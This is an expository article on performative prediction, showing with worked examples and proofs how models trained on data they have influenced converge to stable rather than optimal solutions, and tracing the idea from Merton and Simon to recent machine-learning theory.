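# Performative prediction and feedback loops between AI systems and the people whose data they learn from

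## What happens when a model changes the people it learns from?

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes or people it predicts. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a forecast about people often affects them, because they hear of it or because an institution acts on it. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), a bank judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In machine learning, developers also train the next model on fresh data from the people an earlier model has influenced, so the effects of that influence look like evidence in the new data. Economists and sociologists worried about versions of this problem for most of the twentieth century, and it has had a mathematical theory since 2020. Chatbots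 increase its scale, because a handful of models now converse with very many of the people whose writing and ratings later models will learn from.

### One turn of the loop

A model is a program with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss, a score of the model's errors on a collection of examples, as low as possible. The examples come from a data distribution, which describes all the cases that could occur and how often each one does. Textbook machine learning assumes that this distribution stays the same whatever the model does. Developers ordinarily retrain a model, fitting it again on newer data, when its predictions start to get worse.

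In a hypothetical example, 100 people write online about whether homework helps young children, and 60 of them think it does. A developer trains a chatbot to give the answer that people give. For simplicity, it must give everyone the same answer. The loss is the share of people who disagree with that answer. "Yes" has a loss of 40% and "no" a loss of 60%, so training settles on "yes". People then ask the chatbot about homework. Most keep their opinion, but one in ten doubters is persuaded, which makes 64 believers and 36 doubters. The developer collects their new posts and their ratings of the chatbot's answers, then trains again. The answer is still "yes", and the loss has dropped to 36%. This looks like progress, but the loss fell because the first chatbot changed four people's minds, and the new one is no better informed about homework.

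Real chatbots differ from this in nearly every detail. They produce long and varied text, they adapt to the user, and developers train them first on an enormous body of writing and then on human judgments of their answers. But the sequence is the same. The model answers many people, and some of their views or wording change. The developer then collects what people write and how they rate the answers, and trains the next model on that data.

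Suppose instead that the chatbot had said "no" and been just as persuasive. One in ten believers would have changed their minds, leaving 54 believers and 46 doubters. The developer therefore has no fixed population to predict, because the split depends on the chatbot. It is 60 to 40 with no chatbot, 64 to 36 with one that says "yes" and 54 to 46 with one that says "no". Perdomo and colleagues express this dependence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that deploying the model with parameters θ causes. They assume that the developer does not know this map. The assumption is realistic, since the developer in the example observes the 64–36 split and has no direct way to learn about the 54–46 one.

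The basic map also has no memory, so deploying the same model at any time must yield the same distribution (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*). They consider this simplicity a virtue, and later work has relaxed the assumption. It is restrictive for opinions and habits of speech. A second year of the same "yes" chatbot would presumably persuade a few more of the 36 doubters, but the basic map cannot represent a change in the population without a change in the model.

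Data also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital examples to distinguish the cases. An ageing population changes a hospital's data regardless of any model. A model that sorts incoming patients by urgency may change which patients turn up without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A model that predicts readmission can change the link between patients' features and readmission, because its warnings trigger follow-up care and patients with the same features no longer come back at the same rate. The chatbot equivalents of these last two cases would be users who start asking different questions and users who ask the same question but now want a different answer.

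### Three routes back into the training data

The most visible route is copied text. Someone posts a product description or essay written by a chatbot, and a crawler later collects the page for a training corpus. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. Growth in the share accelerated from 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023 to 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and to 8.1 points a year after that. The count includes pages that people wrote and an AI edited, and developers filter what they crawl, so the estimate is not the machine-written share of any actual training set.

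Users' selections and ratings are another route. Developers train on signals such as which of two drafts a user picks, whether they press a thumbs-up button, and whether they give up and leave. One problem is that a chatbot's ratings cover only the answers it gave. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar gap in lending, where a lender's records show repayment only for the applicants it approved, so the next model has no repayment data on those the last one rejected. The raters can also change. If a model serves one group badly and its members leave, the developer loses their judgments, and over several rounds the group's share of the training data can shrink, in extreme cases to nothing.

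A model can also learn from human behaviour that it has already altered. A person who types every word unaided may still use a phrase, or hold a view, that came from a chatbot. The four converts in the homework example are a case of this. The mechanism is clearest in systems that are older and simpler than chatbots. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Staff contact patients based on the predictions, and this outreach becomes part of the histories on which the next model trains. The paper describes a Mexican social-services system in the same terms: its interventions reshape the household profiles that it later receives as data. Both cases show that a model can alter its future data by changing what happens to people, but they don't establish how large this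 effect is for chatbots.

The routes call for different remedies. A developer can try to detect and remove copied text, and can collect ratings from people other than the model's own users. Altered behaviour is much harder to deal with, because nothing in a sincerely written sentence shows that the idea came from the model. Detecting the effect requires comparing people who used the model with similar people who did not, and the more popular the model, the fewer non-users remain. One conversation can also influence training through every route. A user rates the "yes" answer highly, pastes it into a blog, and a month later repeats it in a forum from memory. The data for the next training run then contains three pieces of support for "yes" that appear separate but come from the same conversation.

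### Predictions that come true and predictions that undo themselves

The bank's forecast of default is self-fulfilling because acting on it helps bring about the default. Video recommendations can work the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes a click more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. A service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

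Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank runs come from trackers and traffic jams from hermits. Where an institution stands between the forecast and the outcome, the effect depends on what the institution does with the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. When one predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. When the other predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital within weeks, staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well.

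Measured accuracy is a bad guide in both hospitals, because it counts as an error any readmission the first model helps prevent and as a success any predicted death the second model contributes to. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) makes the more general point that a predictor can shape outcomes so that they look just like draws from its own forecasts. An observer with only those data would conclude that the predictor was excellent and had no influence on the outcomes.

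The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that causes its own confirmation, held by people who wrongly think it was true all along. Identifying one requires knowing whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and the cleanest way to find out is by experiment. Researchers have told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential, and then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. A similar experiment with a chatbot would give randomly chosen users different versions and test whether the groups become less alike. Collecting more data from users who all had the same version cannot answer the question.

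Checking a model on its current users can also mislead its developer. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect an app's existing users, its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users change in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population changes in ways that contradict them, so the model looks more accurate to the developer than it is for the wider population. This is a mathematical bound on how badly things can go, not an estimate of how often they do.

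### From economic forecasts to machine learning

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic activity and thereby make itself wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Correcting for the reaction does not seem to help. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later article by two economists who thought they had an answer, describes how the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

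*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduced the sociologist Robert K. Merton's term for a belief that makes itself true. He gives the example of a fictional solvent bank in 1932 that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice, and his example of trade unions resembles retraining more closely than the bank does. White unionists excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few ways to earn a living except strikebreaking, and the unionists then took the strikebreaking they saw as confirmation of their belief. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He called the opposite case, in which a prophecy destroys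 itself, the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote.

In the 1950s the debate turned to elections. A published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect), and either way it affects the result it is meant to forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, showed that a correct public forecast can still exist, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. But Palacio-Vera objects that to find that forecast, a forecaster must know how people will respond, including how many will believe it, and may never be able to know this. Perdomo's 2025 paper gave the first efficient general method for finding such forecasts, and also showed that a forecast can match the outcomes it causes and still be very poor.

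The best-known real case comes from financial markets. In 1973 economists published what became the standard mathematical model for pricing options, contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, as MacKenzie (2006) relates in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. In an earlier article, *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the model came to fit because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to hunt for mispriced options, not simply because it had discovered existing price patterns. The extent of this effect is disputed. Critics regard the October 1987 crash, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, as evidence that the market never really fitted the model.

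De Unánue and Sobrino summarize MacKenzie's later work, which sorts such influence into three grades: people may merely use a model, using it may change what they do, or using it may make the world more like the model. They hold that deployed machine learning reaches at least the middle grade. That claim seems safe for systems that decide who gets a loan or a home visit, but whether it holds for chatbots has to be measured.

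Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the word "performative" came from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being spoken, as "I promise" makes a promise. The new theory differs from the earlier economics in ways that matter for chatbots. Morgenstern's forecaster issued one number for a whole economy, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the population shifts as these small effects add up. People's characteristics can change as well as their outcomes. The theory also doesn't require that the model be able to predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private, so a forecast that agrees with its own consequences may still be a bad forecast. Engineers had seen retraining as a way to keep up with changing data,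 but Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a process that can converge to a stable model, which retraining on the data it induces would leave unchanged.

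## What is the difference between a stable model and an optimal one?

A developer who reaches a stable model can stop retraining, because fresh data would only lead back to the same parameters. The stable model is the best one for the current population, but the model has partly shaped that population. A different model might have a lower loss on the population it would produce. To tell a stable model from an optimal one, we have to track which model shapes the data and which model the developer scores on them.

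### One model sets the data, another takes the test

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a single example z. Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk as follows:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over examples z from D(θ)

Here θ is the deployed model, which shapes the data, and θ′ is a model that the developer scores on those data, perhaps without ever deploying it. Performative risk is the special case in which one model does both jobs, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). It is the loss that the developer actually incurs after deployment. The two kinds of model are then:

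- A model θ is **stable** if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′.
- A model θ is **optimal** if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every alternative θ′.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the two conditions side by side in much this way. They differ only in which data is used to score the alternatives. For stability, each alternative is scored on the data that the stable model produced, while for optimality it is scored on the data that it would produce itself. An optimal model's performative risk therefore can't be higher than a stable model's, but neither property implies the other.

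In the homework example, the chatbot that says "yes" is both stable and optimal. Its loss is 36%, against 64% for "no" on the same data. The chatbot that says "no" isn't stable, because 54 people still believe in homework after its persuasion, so retraining would switch the answer to "yes". Now suppose the chatbot persuades half of those who disagree with it instead of one in ten. A "no" chatbot then leaves only 30 believers, so retraining keeps the answer at "no". A "yes" chatbot leaves only 20 doubters, so it is stable too. "Yes" is still optimal, with a loss of 20% against 30% for "no", but a developer who started with "no" would never see data suggesting that "yes" would do better.

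### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the example to loans and works through the algebra. Applicants come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability ½ + θX, so a larger slope θ means that the bank distinguishes more sharply between the types. The true probability of repayment is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the difference between the types that would exist regardless of the prediction, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. The slope of the outcome, μ + εθ, therefore grows as the bank's predictions become more extreme.

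The loss is the squared error. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first part is noise that no forecast can remove, and the second is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability. For the coin this gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ′)²

When the bank retrains, it treats the data as fixed and chooses θ′. Only the last term depends on θ′, and it is zero when θ′ = μ + εθ, so retraining sets the slope of the prediction to the slope the bank observes in the outcomes. A model is stable when these two slopes are already equal, that is, when θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

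The optimal model needs a different calculation, because changing the model also changes the data. Setting θ′ = θ gives PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two answers agree only if ε is zero. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the numbers are:

| Model | Slope of prediction | Slope of outcome | Noise | Penalty for wrong probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
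| Trained on the original data | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts. It gives the better type a 64.3% chance of repaying, and 64.3% of them repay. The optimal model gives them a 75% chance, but only 67.5% repay. For the other type, it predicts 25%, but 32.5% repay. These exaggerated predictions push the two types' repayment rates further apart, which makes each applicant's outcome less uncertain. The lower uncertainty reduces the model's average loss by more than the inaccurate probabilities increase it.

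A bank that deployed the optimal model and then looked at its data would probably think the model had a bug, because its predictions would be too extreme. On those data, a slope of 0.175 would cut the loss from 0.225 to 0.219. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) defines a model's stability gap as the amount by which retraining would lower the loss if the data stayed the same, which here is 0.0056. But once the bank deploys the retrained model, the types move closer together, the slope of the outcome falls to about 0.153, and the loss rises to about 0.227.

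Calculus also shows why retraining stops short of the optimal model. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the slope of the performative risk into a part from changing the model on fixed data and a part from the data moving in response. Naive retraining uses only the fixed-data part. For the coin, that part is zero at the stable model, but the part from moving data is −0.086, so a slightly larger θ would lower the risk. At the optimal model, the two parts are +0.15 and −0.15, which cancel.

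If predictions are self-defeating, ε is negative and the optimal model instead understates the difference between the types, because predicting the full difference would shrink it and make the outcomes noisier. With ε = −0.3, the stable slope is 0.077 and the optimal slope is 0.0625, while outcomes under the optimal model have a slope of 0.081.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that an institution can put decoupled risk into practice by using two models. A bank could publish one model for applicants to respond to and secretly use another to predict repayment. In the coin example, the best strategy is to publish the most extreme model allowed, θ = 1, which raises the slope of the outcome to 0.4, and to predict with a private model that has exactly that slope. This reduces the loss to 0.09, compared with 0.225 for the best single model used for both purposes. They prove that for strongly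 convex losses, including this one, such deception lowers the loss whenever the optimal single model isn't stable.

### A stable price that earns nothing

In the coin example, the stable model is only about 2% worse than the optimal one. Izzo and colleagues give a pricing example in which the stable model is far worse. In a version with one product and round numbers, demand is 9 − 1.5 × price. The "model" is the price, the data are the quantities that customers buy, and the loss is minus the revenue.

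Suppose the seller charges 2 and sells 6 units. A seller who treats those 6 units as fixed will conclude that a higher price would bring in more money. The same reasoning applies at every price where there is any demand. At a price of 6, demand is zero, so a seller who treats it as fixed expects to earn nothing at any price and has no reason to change. The stable price is therefore 6, which earns nothing. The optimal price is 3, which sells 4.5 units and earns 13.5.

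Izzo and colleagues simulated five products with demand that fell in the same way. When the seller adjusted prices in small steps and ignored the effect on demand, prices settled at the stable values of about 4.4, twice the optimal prices. Real shopkeepers know that their prices affect demand, but a developer who retrains on the latest data makes the simulated seller's mistake, because retraining ignores the model's effect on that data.

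The problem can also arise when the loss is not revenue. In another of their simulations, the model predicts an outcome from a single feature, and the feature's true coefficient rises by 1.67 for each unit increase in the model's own coefficient. With their settings, the formulas give a stable coefficient of about 8.0 and an optimal one of about −0.84, so the feature raises the prediction in the stable model but lowers it in the optimal one. Retraining converged to the stable coefficient, where the loss was more than ten times the optimal loss. The data were synthetic and the feedback was very strong, so this is evidence that such a gap can occur, but not that it usually does.

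### A bound on the distance

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must be close together under three assumptions:

- **Limited sensitivity.** The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance: if each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least average distance one must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other.
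- **Limited effect of the data on the loss.** Moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L.
- **Strong convexity.** On fixed data, a model at distance d from the best one has a loss at least γd²/2 higher. The number γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards.

Every stable model then lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal model. To prove this, let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. The stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so the optimal model's loss on those data is at least γd²/2 higher. Switching to the data that the optimal model produces moves the distribution by at most εd, so it lowers the optimal model's loss by at most Lεd. By the definition of optimality, the resulting loss can't exceed the stable model's loss on the data the stable model produces, so the drop must be at least γd²/2. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd,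 which rearranges to d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound can be loose. For the coin, L = 2 and γ = 2 (taking L over the full range of θ from 0 to 1), so the bound is 0.6, while the actual distance is 0.107. The bound doesn't apply to the pricing example, because revenue for a fixed quantity sold is linear in the price, so γ is zero. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) derives a distance bound for a variant that accounts for errors in the estimated data. It describes the gap as intrinsic to such problems, so a better algorithm for reaching the stable model would not remove it.

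*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can also be uninformative. In its example, deploying the model θ makes every data point equal to εθ. With constants chosen for simplicity, the loss on a data point z is θ²/2 − θz. Let ε be 0.7 and let θ range from −10 to 10. For a fixed z, the best model is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, and θ converges to zero, the only stable model. The performative risk is −0.2θ², which is 0 at the stable model and lower everywhere else, reaching −20 at either end of the range.

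Retraining has therefore converged reliably to the worst model available. The loss is strongly convex and all the assumptions of the distance bound hold, but the bound is 14, and no model in the range is more than 10 away from zero. Widening the range can make the gap in loss arbitrarily large. A small ε is thus not reassuring by itself, because it has to be judged against the curvature of the loss and how strongly the loss reacts to the data.

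### When is the optimal model easy to find?

If the performative risk is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, a developer who keeps adjusting the model to lower it will reach the minimum. In the example just given, it is dome-shaped, even though the loss on any fixed data is convex. Let β be the most that the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when an example moves by one unit. Miller and colleagues show that, under one further condition, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex if ε is at most γ/(2β). This is half of γ/β, the level below which retraining is sure to converge. Between the two levels, the performative risk can fail to be convex even though retraining converges, as in the example with ε = 0.7.

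The further condition is called mixture dominance. Suppose we deploy a model whose parameters lie halfway between those of any two models, A and B. Any model's average loss on the resulting data must be no higher than its average loss on an equal mixture of the data that deploying A and deploying B would produce. The coin satisfies this condition. Its threshold is ε = ½, where the coefficient 1 − 2ε in its performative risk changes sign. The coin never reaches this threshold because its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

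For some kinds of influence, the performative risk stays convex however strong the effect is. Miller and colleagues consider a forecast of an election margin in which predicting a large win discourages people from voting. The risk stays convex in this example if the forecast shifts the margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters and the loss is the squared error.

Convexity makes the optimal model easier to find, but it doesn't improve the stable one. In a case of another of their examples, an outcome averages 10 whatever the model does, but its standard deviation equals the number predicted. Retraining fits the average, so the stable prediction is 10, with a mean squared error of 100. Predicting 5 misses the average by 5 but halves the standard deviation, and the error falls to 50. The performative risk is convex here, and retraining still settles at twice the lowest possible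 loss.

### Why settle for a stable model?

Izzo and colleagues think that research on stability overlooks the goal of training, which is to make the deployed model's loss low. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, whose ideas are accepted there but may make no sense outside it. They are right about the mathematics, but there are still practical reasons to aim for stability, and perhaps some moral ones.

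The main practical reason to aim for a stable model is that a developer can check whether a model is stable. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, this takes only the data from the model's own deployment, which the developer can use to retrain it and see whether the parameters change. To check whether the model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that it would produce. The developer can get those data only by deploying the other models or by guessing at the distribution map.

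Methods for influence-aware optimization combine trial deployments with assumptions about the data. Izzo and colleagues estimate how the data respond by comparing successive deployments, and they assume that the mathematical form of the distribution is known. Miller and colleagues deploy a series of randomly chosen models, fit a simple model of how the population responds, and then optimize against that. In their simulations, this worked well and needed far less data than generic trial and error. But in lending, it would subject real applicants to randomly chosen credit rules. An error in the fitted response could also lead the developer to choose a model that is neither stable nor optimal.

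Calibration is another reason. A person who reads a forecast usually wants to know how likely the event is, and the optimal coin model gives a deliberately wrong answer. Its lower loss benefits the bank but not necessarily the applicants, and the type whose repayment rate falls from 36% to 32.5% presumably doesn't benefit. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the average outcome always equals the model's prediction, but outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher. The optimal model predicts zero for everyone, and every outcome is then zero. If the outcomes were exam scores, it would be a terrible model to deploy. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that anyone choosing a loss for a social setting has to weigh accuracy against the effects on the people concerned.

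In the same example, every model is stable, so retraining never changes the model, and stability gives no reason to prefer one model over another. In other cases, no model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so every prediction leads to an outcome that calls for a different one. The optimal prediction is ½, with a squared error of ¼. They prove that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is limited and the parameters lie in a bounded, closed range.

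A stable model can still affect the people it makes predictions about. Before the bank deployed any model, 60% of the better type of applicant would have repaid, compared with 40% of the other type. Under the stable model, the figures are 64.3% and 35.7%. The model predicts the difference between the types accurately, but deploying it increased that difference by more than 40%, from 20 percentage points to 28.6.

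## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model, even when one exists. Successive models can circle the stable one or move away from it. If there are several stable models, the first model deployed can determine which one the developer ends up with.

### A forecast that comes true

Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that a forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the result, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain his argument by drawing a curve in a square. A pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and R(p) is the share the candidate then wins. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the result up the side, so a forecast comes true wherever the curve R meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the result can't be lower than 0%, and ends on or below it, because the result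 can't be higher than 100%. If R has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true.

Votes come in whole numbers, so a real curve moves in jumps and could cross the diagonal without meeting it. This matters little in a large electorate. If one extra vote in the forecast sways only a few real votes, some forecast will miss by a few votes at most.

Even when some forecast would come true if published, a pollster who corrects the forecast after each result may never reach it. Suppose a strong underdog effect makes the result R(p) equal to 1 − p when the forecast is p. A forecast of 50% would come true, but a pollster who starts at 60% sees a result of 40%, publishes 40% next time, sees 60%, and alternates between the two forever. Now suppose there is a mild bandwagon effect, with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast that comes true is 60%, and a pollster who starts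 at 40% moves to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. The gap halves each time because one extra point in the forecast moves the result by only half a point.

### Why each round shrinks the gap

Perdomo and colleagues extend this reasoning from a single forecast to a model with many parameters. They measure the population's response by the sensitivity ε from the previous section's distance bound. In the coin example, raising the slope by 0.1 changes each type's probability of repaying by 0.03. This moves 3% of applicants between "repays" and "defaults", a distance of one unit, so ε is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3.

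When the data move in this way, retraining moves the model too. Two numbers from the previous section, the smoothness constant β and the curvature γ, limit how far the model moves. β caps how much the slope of the loss changes when an example moves by one unit. Strong convexity also implies that, on fixed data, the slope of the average loss at a distance r from the best model is at least γr.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ). Take two deployed models, θ and θ′, at a distance d from each other, and let r be the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′). With a single parameter, the proof goes as follows:

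1. On the data from θ′, the average loss is lowest at G(θ′), so its slope there is zero.
2. Keep the model G(θ′) but switch to the data from θ. The data move by at most εd, so the slope changes by at most βεd. Since it started at zero, its size is now at most βεd.
3. On the data from θ, the best model is G(θ), which is a distance r away. By strong convexity, the slope at G(θ′) is at least γr.
4. Therefore γr ≤ βεd, which means that r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

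With many parameters, the same steps work if we measure the slope along the line between the two retrained models.

Each round thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so the steps from one model to the next shrink fast enough to add up to a finite distance. The models therefore approach a limit, and that limit is stable. There can't be a second stable model, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and bring them closer together.

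The factor also determines how quickly retraining settles. Cutting the distance to the stable model a thousandfold takes at most 6 rounds if the factor is 0.3, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. A navigation service may see traffic settle within hours of an update, but a bank can wait years to learn who defaults, so even six rounds could take too long. It is also hard to say which real systems meet the condition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* found no study that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments.

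### The coin, round by round

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence whenever ε is below 1. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, each retraining replaces the slope θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ. The table shows two banks. One starts with the model trained on the original data, and the other starts with the most extreme forecasts possible, 100% for one type and 0% for the other.

| Round | Slope, starting at 0.1 | Performative risk | Slope, starting at 0.5 | Performative risk |
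|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.2340 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.1300 | 0.2308 | 0.2500 | 0.2250 |
| 2 | 0.1390 | 0.2299 | 0.1750 | 0.2273 |
| 3 | 0.1417 | 0.2297 | 0.1525 | 0.2288 |
| 4 | 0.1425 | 0.2296 | 0.1458 | 0.2293 |
| 5 | 0.1428 | 0.2296 | 0.1437 | 0.2295 |

Both banks converge to the stable slope of 0.1429. Each round multiplies their distance from it by exactly 0.3, so the theorem's bound is tight here. The second bank happens to deploy the optimal model in round 1, and its loss rises in every later round as it retrains. Convergence means only that the model stops changing, and its final loss can be higher than its loss in an earlier round.

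### What fails without each assumption

The coin's probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, which keeps its feedback weak. Perdomo and colleagues remove this limit in an example where the outcome can be any number. The outcome equals 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, and the loss is the squared error, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, the prediction rises by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, there is a stable model at −1, but a developer who starts at 0 gets 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Strong self-defeating feedback makes the predictions swing back and forth by growing amounts. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, the stable prediction is 0.4, but a developer who starts at 0.5 gets 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625 and 0.906.

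Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a credit simulation that combined real loan records with made-up applicant reactions. In a version with two features, retraining converged near the optimal model when applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly.

Without strong convexity, repeated retraining may never settle down, however weak the feedback is. Suppose the loss is yθ, the model θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, where ε is positive. If θ is even slightly positive, so is y, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. That model makes y negative, so the next round of retraining gives θ = 1, and the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is. This happens because a linear loss has no curvature, so a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

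Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. Perdomo and colleagues construct such a loss, whose slope changes abruptly at a point that depends on the data. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5 forever.

Limited sensitivity rules out jumps in the population's response. In the previous section's example, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches ½, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Jumps are likely wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating reportedly jumps at the predicted risk level that triggers extra help.

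The same paper shows that a developer can avoid many of these failures by accepting a mixture of models instead of a single one. The developer runs a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, and then picks at random from the models it deployed. This mixture is stable in the sense that no fixed model does noticeably better than the mixture, on average, on the data those models produced. The result needs no assumption about how people respond.

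In the cutoff example, the developer could predict the average of all outcomes so far, instead of only the latest one. After a first prediction of 0, the predictions are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, approaching the optimal prediction of ½. So keeping old data can make predictions settle down when retraining on only the newest data would keep them swinging. But finding a single stable model when εβ/γ is above 1 is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

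### Neural networks

The convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by stating their conditions in terms of the model's predictions. People mostly respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters, and the squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the parameters.

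In their version, each round multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most √(Cε)M/γ. The sensitivity ε now measures how much the data change when predictions change, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how much rarer a model can make any kind of case. They also need a stricter measure of distance between distributions, which requires every model to leave the same set of cases possible. A chatbot that got people to use a phrase nobody had used before would violate this requirement. They show that if the earth mover's distance is used instead, retraining can oscillate for any ε.

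The guarantee is weaker for a network of fixed size, because averaging two such networks' predictions may give a function that no network of that size can produce. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore prove only that retraining gets close to a stable classifier, and only if twice the factor above is less than 1. They tested this in a credit simulation in which rejected applicants swapped their easily changed features for someone else's. Retraining converged at both settings where the theory predicted it would. The network had six hidden units, so the test checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about chatbots.

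### Populations with memory and competing models

Earlier models can still affect people's behavior after a new one is deployed. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) accounts for this by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. An equilibrium is then a model and a distribution such that the model is best for that distribution and the distribution no longer changes under that model.

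Memory makes convergence harder. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the model's prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each round replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ, and the models converge only if ε is below ½. With ε = 0.6, the predictions go from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep growing, whereas they would settle at 2.5 without the memory term εd. In general, Brown and colleagues prove convergence when ε is below 1/(1 + β/γ), compared with γ/β for a population without memory.

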